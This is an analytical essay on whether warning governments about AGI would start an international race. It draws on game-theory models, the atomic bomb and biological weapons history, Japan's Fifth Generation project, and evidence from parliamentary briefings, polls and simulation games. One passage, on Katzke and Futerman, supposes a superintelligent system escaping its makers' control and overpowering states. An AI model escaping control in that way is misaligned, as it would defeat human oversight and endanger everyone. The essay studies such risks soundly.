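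An alert could push officials toward racing or toward restraint. If they take in only that AGI would be powerful, A − B grows and the prisoner's dilemma becomes more likely. If they also accept that haste could be catastrophic, c grows and restraint becomes possible. In the model's terms, people who feared that officials would grasp AGI's power more readily than its danger were worried that a warning would raise A − B more than c. The model gives clear grounds both for that worry and for explaining the danger to officials who have already heard about the power.

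Even if c is large, restraint depends on each country trusting the other to hold back. If c is 20 and the gain from accelerating is 12, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 60 per cent likely to do the same. Even a false rumour of a foreign project could push its confidence below that level. This is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification, which would let each side show the other that it was holding back.

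In another version of the model, the countries keep investing until AGI arrives and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose the dangers are small (c = 5) and each country picks one pace and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as the baseline pace earns at least 0.8 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 7. News that AGI is near could therefore undo an arrangement that was stable while AGI seemed distant, much as Levin and Maas expected.

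The kind of danger that officials hear about may matter as well as the amount. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that choose how far to push a dangerous technology. If stopping removes the risk, a higher level of danger always shortens the race. If the risk persists after the firms stop, only the prospect of growing danger restrains them. In that case, a constant danger, however severe, leaves them less of a future to protect and can prolong the race. If governments reason similarly, telling them that the next step would be much more dangerous could restrain them more than telling them that existing AI is very dangerous.

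Other writers also reject the view that states are bound to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, contrasts AI with a simple nuclear race in which building a bomb lowers a country's payoff by 1 but lets it take 2 from a rival that has none, so each country does better by building one whatever the other does. A 2026 paper by Roussel and others identifies conditions under which a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest, according to *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven. The paper treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

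### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman think the conditions for restraint follow from the case for racing itself. Advocates of racing, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect their survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what a race would then be like.

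A state project to build superintelligence would probably lead to war, because a nuclear-armed rival would see it as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. The state could avoid war only if its rivals had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race themselves. In the first case, the state would have no need to race them. In the second, the project's energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. In the third, the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

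The state that won would also face a high risk of losing control of its system. A system that could defeat every army would be a mortal danger to its makers if it escaped, and the sudden jump in capability needed for a decisive advantage would leave them little time to develop new methods of control. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their country, so an American project might destroy the democracy it was meant to defend.

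Katzke and Futerman allow that a state might still choose to build. They imagine American leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't, which they consider as bad as losing control. These leaders would build it, but an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent would make restraint the safer choice, even if they cared only about their own country.

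The argument is persuasive against anyone who believes that superintelligence would bring total military dominance. It is weaker against an official who expects a large but limited advantage, because such an official has less reason to fear either a pre-emptive attack or a system that could overpower the state, and may still want a national project. The argument also assumes that states are well informed. Someone who makes the ignition argument could reply that the danger comes from a half-informed government, which might see the military advantage but dismiss the risk of losing control. In the terms used by Abraham and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman have shown that c should be large for anyone who thinks A − B is enormous, but not that officials will see the connection.

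### Sabotage as a deterrent

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of sabotage could deter states from trying to dominate others through AI. A state that tried would expect its rivals to disable the project through cyberattacks or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, it helps for governments to know about AGI, because a state has no reason to threaten a rival's project unless it understands what the project could do.

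The threat would work only if states could detect a project in time and stop it without starting a larger war. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, gives several reasons to doubt that they could. Sarah Kreps notes that rivals cannot count AI progress the way they count missiles, since much of it lies in data, code and private computing clusters. A state might therefore miss a real project or attack a harmless one. Karl Mueller observes that many forms of sabotage could remain covert. A country that cannot tell who attacked it cannot credibly threaten to retaliate, so fear of reprisal might not limit sabotage.

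James Fearon, in the same collection, questions whether states would need to make such threats. He thinks AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike, because the attacker could never fully test its plan and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep systems off networks. If he is right, neither racing nor sabotage is as urgent as it seems. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might still attack.

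*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests that states might carry out the sabotage, not just fear it. In its single-round game between the United States and China, cooperation produces the most economic growth, yet mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument depends on the threat alone deterring states, as it has with nuclear weapons. That comparison is uncertain because a cyberattack on a data centre is a far smaller step than a nuclear strike, so a government might be much more willing to take it.

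### Whether speed could steady relations

Kreps disputes that a slower approach to AGI would be safer. She argues that the greatest danger comes from the period before AGI, when states know that something important is on the way but cannot judge how far their rivals have got or what they intend. Governments in that position tend to assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker and more open race would shorten the period before AGI. AGI might then help governments foresee how an opponent would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid wars that neither side wants.

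Her argument depends on rivals being able to follow one another's progress through published tests, the amount of computing power in use and similar signs. She recognises that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may lose by doing so. She also places full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which makes the ambiguous period long and strengthens the case for shortening it. Miles Brundage, who wrote the opposing chapter, expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is closer to right, much less of the ambiguous period remains to be shortened.

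Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because competition leads developers to cut corners. He points out that the leading American companies' own policies allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside testing before a release took days or weeks in 2025, while two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. He admits that part of that change may reflect better procedures. Still, his evidence comes from actual AI development, while Kreps relies mainly on an analogy with the early Cold War and on an untried use of AGI.

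The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues partly supports Kreps. In the model, openness reduces the danger when luck still plays a large part in the result, as is most likely early in a race. When the race is close and nearly over, openness increases the pressure to cut corners. But Kreps is chiefly concerned about wars that begin through misunderstanding, while Emery-Xu and colleagues are concerned about accidents. Near the end of a race, openness might make war less likely and an accident more likely, and neither Kreps nor Emery-Xu and colleagues weigh these two dangers against each other.

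### What officials would have to believe

All these conclusions depend on values the modellers supply. Nobody has measured how much the American or Chinese government would mind the other's success, how much it thinks being first is worth, or how likely it considers a disaster. Yet in the example based on Abraham and colleagues, raising the perceived harm of a disaster from 11 to 13 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which restraint is stable.

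Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it, which they list among the limits of their work. One government might think the danger is trivial while the other thinks it is grave. They might also want different things, since the United States may care more about building the most advanced models and China more about spreading AI through its economy. Using a single set of payoffs for each government also leaves out disagreements within it. A finance ministry that has to pay for a national project may judge its value quite differently from the defence ministry that asks for it.

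An observer cannot infer a government's beliefs about AGI from its actions alone. The models predict restraint both from an official who thinks AGI is science fiction, and so sees no prize, and from one who believes in AGI, fears it and trusts the rival to hold back. But a warning that convinced the sceptic of AGI's power without convincing him of its danger could start the race that the ignition argument predicts.

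## What happened when scientists alerted governments before

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of scientists telling governments about a technology that might decide a war. Between 1939 and 1942, physicists and chemists in Germany, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union told their own governments that uranium might make an enormously powerful explosive. Two biological weapons programmes and a computing programme of the 1980s are rougher comparisons.

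### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning that it might lead to explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. No British bomb programme followed. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that the leading British physicists found such secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

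In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. If each split released neutrons, those neutrons could split more atoms, and Germany might build a bomb. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *America 1938 through November 1940* that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, meaning about ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard thought that they both wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi did this by playing down an unlikely event while he himself prepared for it.

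Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question. By mid-March both groups had found the neutrons. The Columbia physicists asked their journal to delay publication, two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. But Joliot's team had already published its first result, and in April it refused to hold back the next. The French doubted that everyone would obey an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. They feared losing the credit and the money for research on nuclear power, and they expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A mistaken American news release had also led them to believe that the main discovery was already public.

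Their second paper, of 22 April 1939, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. It was written for other scientists, but Weart credits it with prompting approaches to the British and German governments at about the same time, and perhaps to the Soviet authorities as well. Not telling officials would have achieved little unless the physicists had also kept their results from one another.

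Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilard withheld a paper of his own and persuaded a Princeton physicist to delay another. Fermi reluctantly kept back a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists later concluded from their own experiments that it would not, so they relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Historians disagree about whose error that was. Walther Bothe made the German measurements. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, reports that Bothe's former students repeated them and blamed Heisenberg for neglecting the error analysis. Whoever was at fault, publishing Fermi's measurement could have corrected the error. By the summer of 1940, a committee of American physicists was vetting papers on fission before publication. The government had declined to organise this, and an admiral had suggested that the scientists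 censor themselves.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. As a review in The New York Review of Books recounts, he correctly inferred that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. So the secrecy that kept a useful fact from Germany also gave the Soviet Union a clue, much as Bostrom's warning about clumsy concealment would suggest.

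### Four approaches to governments

| Country | Alert | First response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth write to the War Office, 24 April 1939 | Reply on 22 August 1939; army project that September | The army gives up on a wartime bomb in 1942 |
| United States | Albert Einstein signs a letter to President Roosevelt, 2 August 1939 | A committee meets on 21 October 1939; $6,000 in February 1940 | Tentative go-ahead on 19 January 1942, after 29 months; final approval on 28 December 1942 |
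| Britain | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls write a memorandum, March 1940 | A committee, code-named MAUD, in spring 1940 | A report in July 1941 that a bomb is feasible, after about 16 months |
| Soviet Union | Flyorov writes to Stalin, April 1942 | A small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 | A full programme after Hiroshima in August 1945, after about 40 months |

Harteck, a Hamburg chemist who advised the army on explosives, made the strongest claim. In his letter, as Weapons and Warfare quotes it, he promised the country that first used the explosive an "unsurpassable advantage" over the others, which is close to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. He explained in 1967 that Germany gave no support to pure science, and "The War Office had the money and so we went to them." Because he was looking for research funding, a pact of silence among worried scientists would not have stopped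 him.

Frisch and Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, wrote because they feared a German bomb and thought the only defence would be the threat to reply with another. Unlike the other letters, theirs included a calculation suggesting that a bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. Most physicists in 1939 had imagined a device containing tons of uranium, so many of them, including Joliot's team, thought a bomb was unlikely for many years.

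### Why Washington took so long

In March 1939, five months before Einstein signed his letter, Fermi explained the possibilities of uranium to a group of US Navy representatives. According to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, they asked only to be kept informed. Szilard heard that a naval adviser later telephoned another physicist to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. In July the same adviser told Szilard that the Navy had almost no means of paying for such research.

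Einstein's letter grew out of a plan to warn Belgium against selling Germany uranium from the large deposits it controlled in the Congo. The economist Alexander Sachs persuaded Szilard that the matter should go to the White House and promised to deliver the letter himself, but he did not see Roosevelt until October. Roosevelt then set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards.

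Szilard and his friends went to the first meeting of the Advisory Committee on Uranium wanting official approval, which would help them raise private money. When funding came up anyway, the Army's representative lectured them that it usually took two wars to learn whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars in any case. Eugene Wigner, a physicist known for his politeness, answered that if weapons mattered so little, perhaps someone should cut the Army's budget. The officer agreed to the $2,000 they had mentioned for graphite, and the promised sum grew to $6,000.

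No American experiment on a chain reaction took place between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. In February 1940 Szilard, who had spent a year trying to stop publication of such research, submitted a paper describing how to make a chain reaction. He had Einstein warn the White House that it would be published unless the government took an interest, which got him another meeting. Later that year Briggs dissolved a technical subcommittee as soon as it had assembled. Its members had been discussing sums of around half a million dollars, and he feared that Congress would investigate if the work failed and the advice turned out to have come from recent immigrants. Columbia did not get its first sizeable contract, for $40,000, until November 1940.

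The Department of Energy's *Early Uranium Research* gives a more favorable account of the government's response, describing it as quick but cautious. In June 1940 Roosevelt moved the work to a new research body under the engineer Vannevar Bush. The work no longer depended on the armed forces for money, and Bush funded several lines of research at once. But nobody had yet decided to build a bomb.

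The British report changed that. On 11 July 1941 a review by the American National Academy of Sciences disappointed Bush. Within days, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he and his deputy James Conant received a draft from the MAUD committee, which had developed Frisch and Peierls's work into an argument that a bomb was feasible. Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but not to begin production, and said he could find the money. In November an American committee reported that enough uranium for a bomb could be separated for between $50 million and $100 million. Roosevelt sent his handwritten approval in January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. By the spring, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, the project had plenty of money, which it had previously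 lacked, but was now under deadlines that left too little time.

The American government spent very little for two years after Einstein, the most famous scientist in the world, warned it of the danger. It acted once it had an estimate of what a bomb would need, which fits Levin and Maas's view that states hold back until money can buy progress. The war makes it hard to tell how much the estimate alone influenced the decision. Roosevelt gave his October instruction before the United States entered the war, but he was already preparing for it, and fear of Germany had been part of the case for acting since Einstein's letter.

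The first link of the ignition argument therefore holds in the American case, but the second took far more than a letter. Einstein's warning led to a committee that Bush later built on, but it is hard to believe the warning would have produced the Manhattan Project without the British calculation. Frisch and Peierls's warning is a better candidate for the alert that mattered, and it went to the British government rather than the American one.

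### Racing a rival that had dropped out

The German army acted on Harteck's suggestion. In September 1939 it drafted physicists into a uranium project, and soon afterwards took over a leading physics institute in Berlin. But Kant estimates that the project had only about seventy to a hundred scientists, scattered among groups that looked down on one another. Many of the leaders defined the work loosely, partly to keep young researchers away from the front.

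In February 1942 the German army reviewed the results of the nuclear research. German work on reactors was roughly level with American and British work. Military leaders concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would not be ready in time for the war, so the army withdrew from the project. After a conference in June with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, a civilian research council took over with the goal of building a reactor. Speer later recalled that Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, but the timetable seems to have mattered more. According to German History in Documents and Images, the regime also expected to win quickly and was unwilling to divert resources to something so slow and expensive.

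The ignition argument predicts that a government at war would start a crash programme if scientists alerted it to a weapon that promised overwhelming advantage. Germany's government received such an alert and did not start one. Its officials asked how long a bomb would take, as American officials did, but got a more discouraging answer.

According to Atomic Archive, the United States had little reliable intelligence about the German effort until late in the war, when an American mission found that it had never left the laboratory and had stalled by mid-1942. While the German army was withdrawing from its project, American officials were speeding up theirs because they thought Germany was ahead. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that there was no German bomb to deter. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the work continued after Germany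 surrendered. Einstein later considered signing the letter a great mistake.

Szilard had reason to fear a German bomb at first. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany controlled uranium mines, and its army did have a project in the autumn of 1939. The mistake was to assume for five years that the project had grown. Something similar happened in the missile race of the late 1950s, which suggests that correcting a false belief about a rival may not end the race it started. The analyst Daniel Ellsberg worked obsessively at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, to prevent a surprise attack by a Soviet force that secret estimates put at hundreds of missiles. When he learned the true count, he saw that his premise was wrong, but the American build-up continued.

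We can only guess how much the scientists' advocacy hastened the bomb. Without the war, and without physicists insisting that Germany might win, the United States would have struggled to justify the expense, and some people think the bomb might have come as much as a decade later. But fission was public knowledge from early 1939, and British and Soviet physicists had reached similar ideas independently. This history better supports the claim that warnings hasten a race than the claim that they create one.

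Germany did not respond to the American project either, apparently because it did not know about it. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) examines conversations among captured German physicists that British intelligence secretly recorded in 1945. Two of the physicists tried to recall signs of American interest in uranium but could remember only scraps of information from 1940, before the Manhattan Project began.

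A few historians have proposed that the German scientists deliberately worked slowly to avoid interesting politicians in a bomb. If so, this would be the clearest known case of the strategy implied by the ignition argument. Kant gives reasons to doubt that they did this. The scientists who spoke to officials in February 1942 saw the meeting as a chance to get money and materials, and after the war several of them had a motive to present their failure as reluctance.

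### The Soviet response

Soviet officials had turned down one appeal before Flyorov wrote. In February 1941 Victor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, urged the defence commissar to start military work on uranium. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* was his last attempt, after leading scientists in Moscow had criticised the idea. That April an expert review of proposals by Maslov and his colleagues called the practical use of nuclear energy "a more or less distant prospect" (*Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*, published by the Wilson Center).

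The Soviet authorities had assumed that no fission weapon was possible in the foreseeable future, but reports from spies changed their minds. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet intelligence reported massive British and American efforts to build such a weapon. A scholarly review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, with first drawing Stalin's attention to the Western plans in early 1942. Flyorov's letter arrived at about the same time, and it is unclear whether it would have made a difference by itself.

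Even then the programme started small. In a letter published by the Wilson Center, Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, pleaded with Beria for more support and pointed to the colossal scale of the work abroad. Stalin gave building the bomb the highest priority only after the United States had used two atomic bombs against Japan.

The Soviet project is the only nuclear case in which a state started a project because a rival had one, so it is the best evidence for the fourth link. But Soviet officials were responding to evidence that competent foreigners were spending heavily, and later to the destruction of Hiroshima. They did nothing when their own scientists described what uranium might do but couldn't point to a foreign project.

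Safety gave way to speed in both the American and Soviet bomb programs. In December 1942 Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor under a sports stand in the middle of Chicago, because the site prepared for it outside the city was not ready. From 1949 the Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals dumped radioactive waste into a river that villagers drank from. The race was not the only reason for neglecting safety, since the United States was at war and the Soviet government cared little for its citizens' health in any industry. But neither government would probably have accepted such risks for a civilian power station that could wait a year.

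### Two cases of an attention hazard

Biological weapons provide the examples that people most often cite when they argue that a warning can give an enemy an idea.

In late 2001 the journalist Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that al-Qaeda had used. It contained a memorandum from April 1999, attributed to Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the organisation. According to the memorandum, which was written to a colleague, al-Qaeda had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily someone could make them. American officials had given such warnings on television and in Congress throughout the late 1990s. Al-Qaeda then recruited a few scientifically trained people and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan, but it is not known to have produced a usable weapon before the American invasion.

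The memorandum is unusually direct evidence, since adversaries seldom write down where they got an idea, but it is still one man's explanation to a colleague he wanted to persuade. Al-Qaeda had reportedly tried to buy uranium in the early 1990s, and a Japanese cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground made news worldwide. Zawahiri probably did not need American officials to tell him that such weapons existed, but they may have told him that the weapons were within a small group's reach and how frightened its target would be.

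The second case is older and rests on weaker evidence. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Historians of Japan's programme report that an army doctor, Shiro Ishii, read about the agreement and concluded that the weapons must be effective if diplomats had taken the trouble to ban them. Japan had signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1970. Ishii later founded Unit 731, whose experiments and attacks killed thousands of people in China.

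Ishii's reading of the Geneva Protocol explains his own interest in biological weapons better than it explains why the Japanese government funded him. He campaigned for years and toured laboratories in Europe and America before the army gave him his own facilities in 1932. By then the army had seized Manchuria and expected a war with the Soviet Union. Ishii also told his superiors that other countries were preparing biological weapons, which resembles the argument about rivals that persuaded officials in Washington and Moscow. Much of what is known about his motives comes from people who spoke after the war.

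If the story is right, a ban, like an alarm, can be an attention hazard, and a treaty restricting AGI would send the same message. But both stories are about people who took the wrong lesson. Every government could read the Geneva Protocol, and most built no biological weapons, though nobody knows how many officials the protocol deterred.

Beliefs about a rival again influenced a weapons programme in the 1970s. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because its leaders assumed that the United States would cheat. President Nixon had genuinely ended the American programme in 1969.

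### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

Governments have already had one small race over artificial intelligence. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason, translate and converse in ordinary language. It cost roughly $400 million. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in cars and were doing so in memory chips, and the ministry's aim was commercial: it wanted them to lead in computing too.

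American computer scientists raised the alarm. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, an AI pioneer at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book calling for a national response. That same year DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes around the same time.

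This case follows the ignition argument's sequence more closely than the German or Soviet bomb does. A state announced a project, experts alerted another government, and that government funded its own programme within about two years. But DARPA already had plans for research of this kind, and Japan's announcement helped it win the money. The race was also very small. As a share of American GDP, DARPA's $100 million a year was less than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak spending.

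Both projects disappointed their sponsors. The self-driving vehicle drove slowly and mistook shadows for obstacles. In the late 1980s a new head of DARPA's computing office, who thought the field had promised too much, sharply cut the office's AI budget. The rest of the initiative shifted to faster computers and faded out by 1993. Japan's project ended in 1992, having built some advanced machines that hardly anyone wanted to buy. The rivalry faded without a negotiated truce as thinking machines came to seem more distant. Levin and Maas warn against taking comfort from this, because even if nine sprints out of ten start too early, the tenth might succeed.

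The episode is almost no evidence about safety, because none of the machines was capable enough to be dangerous. But it suggests that officials will fund AI because a rival has announced a plan, long before anyone has demonstrated a capability as striking as AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go.

### What the cases leave out

Historians study the letters to Stalin and Roosevelt because bombs followed. If fission had turned out to be useless, Einstein's letter would be a curiosity and hardly anyone would have looked for Maslov's. Even the failed alerts we know about, such as Szilard's British patent and Fermi's talk to the Navy, are remembered because the same technology later succeeded. Scientists have presumably warned governments about many other weapons, and most of those warnings probably led to no action. A fair estimate of how often an alert leads to a state project would include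 them, and would almost certainly be lower than the nuclear cases suggest.

All four nuclear alerts also reached governments that were at war or expecting one soon. War gave them a specific enemy, a deadline and money that no legislature would question. The deadline strengthened the case for a bomb in the United States but weakened it in Germany, where officials rejected anything that could not be ready in time. A peacetime government has less reason to hurry, but it may be more willing to pay for something ten years away.

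An atomic bomb was also a single device with one obvious use. In 1939 no company was selling one, and an official who had not spoken to a physicist or read the science pages was unlikely to hear about it. Companies can make money from AI long before it reaches AGI, and ministers can try it on their own phones. Any one warning therefore matters less than Frisch and Peierls's memorandum did. Governments also have many reasons to support AI that have nothing to do with defeating a rival.

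## How legislators, voters and role-players respond when told

Telling people about AGI and seeing whether they want to race is a more direct test of the claim that warnings would start a race than studying history. Campaigners have done this in legislators' offices, pollsters in surveys and researchers in simulation games. The results are mainly evidence about two steps in the argument: whether people who hear a warning come to believe that AGI could decide the balance of power, and whether those who believe it want the state to build AGI.

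### Briefings in Washington and Westminster

In May and June 2023 Akash Wasil, who worked on AI policy and feared that advanced AI could cause human extinction, held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, many of them arranged through cold emails. He reported that staff were generally willing to discuss catastrophic risks. But he is the only source for this, and he chose whom to contact and argued for restraint. ChatGPT had also been in the news for months, so most of the staff had probably heard about powerful AI already.

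ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has briefed British legislators on a larger scale. In late 2024 its staff began writing to parliamentarians they did not know. They told those who agreed to meet that superintelligence might cause human extinction and asked them to support a public statement. At one point the group reported about 60 meetings and 20 signatories. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* gives a success rate of one in three. Most of these lawmakers knew AI mainly from occasional use of chatbots, so for many of them the briefing was probably the kind of alert the ignition argument describes.

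ControlAI says it has since briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office, and counts more than 100 supporters. By 5 May 2026 it was reporting 125 signatories from several parties, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum. These totals cover only Britain.

The later totals suggest a success rate of about two in three, twice the earlier figure. But ControlAI also gives members of the public tools for contacting politicians, so some supporters may have signed without a briefing. A politician may also find it easier to sign once a hundred colleagues have done so. Both rates are weak evidence about Parliament as a whole, because legislators who dislike the subject can ignore the email. Westminster has 650 MPs and several hundred peers, so 125 signatories are a small minority.

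ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Its supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. These politicians accepted the security argument and asked for regulation, whereas people who feared alerting governments had expected talk of national security to make politicians want the technology. In July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that a growing number of London politicians shared the supporters' view. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading the campaign.

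Politicians could only endorse restraint or decline to sign the statement, though. An MP who left a briefing wanting a British AGI project would be counted the same as one who thought the subject absurd. ControlAI does not claim that the signatures measure anything beyond support for its position. They show that many politicians will publicly endorse restraint after hearing about superintelligence, but not how many of the others came to favour speed.

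ControlAI also had a policy to propose, unlike many of those who stayed out of politics before 2023. It drafted a bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. ControlAI's listeners heard about the danger and a possible remedy in the same meeting, which may largely explain their response.

Support for restraint is easy to win in Britain because few people expect the country to reach superintelligence first, so an MP who calls for regulation gives up little chance of world dominance. An American senator or a member of China's leadership might respond differently, and campaigners can't reach China's leaders by cold email.

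One reader of ControlAI's account concluded that if a small group could sway politicians by frightening them, lobbyists with something to offer should be able to sway them further. A legislator who gives support after one meeting may withdraw it after a visit from a company arguing that regulation would give China the lead.

Signature totals also don't show how often listeners brought up China themselves. A little American evidence on this comes from a meeting about AGI described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), where two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, joined experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions. Participants thought the concept of AGI was contested, but broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could threaten national security and global stability. They considered China central to the problem, though panellists cautioned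 against describing it simply as a race. Participants also looked for ways to prepare for misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and loss of control. Foster is a physicist and Lieu has a degree in computer science, so neither is a typical member of Congress, and a meeting about risk attracts people who already take risk seriously.

### Surveys of the public

Survey experiments can avoid some of these problems by deciding at random who reads which message. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in June 2018 as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults, which they published in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. All the respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

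- The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior national security official.
- The second warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning but appealed to common humanity, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking.

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both, and agreement with one hardly predicted agreement with the other.

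Only the Musk article clearly changed respondents' views, lowering agreement with the statement about military investment by a reported 27 per cent. The article urging Americans to stay ahead had no clear effect, which counts against the idea that news of a race is enough to make people want to speed up, at least among ordinary citizens reading a few sentences. But every respondent, including those who read no article, had already heard that a race was beginning, so the experiment could not measure the effect of that news. It also concerned surveillance, autonomous weapons and similar systems, not AGI. And since each article quoted a different person, it is unclear whether readers responded to the warning about war or to Musk.

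More recent polls have also found that people want both safety and the lead. In the spring of 2025 Gallup surveyed Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt that promotes American technological leadership. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A politician could cite this poll, without misrepresenting it, in support of either a treaty or a national project.

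Voters are more cautious when asked about superintelligence. In a Future of Life Institute poll published in October 2025, 64 per cent of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. A YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025 found that 60 per cent of British adults would ban developing AI smarter than humans. Both organisations campaign for restrictions and chose the questions. Neither question mentioned a rival that might go ahead anyway, which, according to the ignition argument, is what would change people's minds.

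None of these polls asked people to choose between a race, a national AGI project and a treaty. A better test would tell a random half of the sample that China had started an AGI project and then offer everyone the same three options. Much higher support for an American project in that half would strengthen the case for the fourth link, the rival's response. Even then, voters may have little influence on a programme that their government starts in secret.

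### What players do in simulation games

Players in simulation games do have to deal with a rival. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about an AI race between the United States, China and leading technology companies. Each turn, players decide how to spend limited resources, and their research moves them along a tree of technologies towards human-level AI and beyond. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) analyse the game, drawing on the experience of people who had run it 43 times over four years.

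Races in the game tended to be destabilising, and players often tried to stop them. Players repeatedly made international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, because a player who steals a rival's system benefits from research it did not do. An unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game at any point. The analysis describes patterns that facilitators noticed over the years, so it is better evidence that players can reach and break agreements than of how often they race, strike a deal or nationalise a company.

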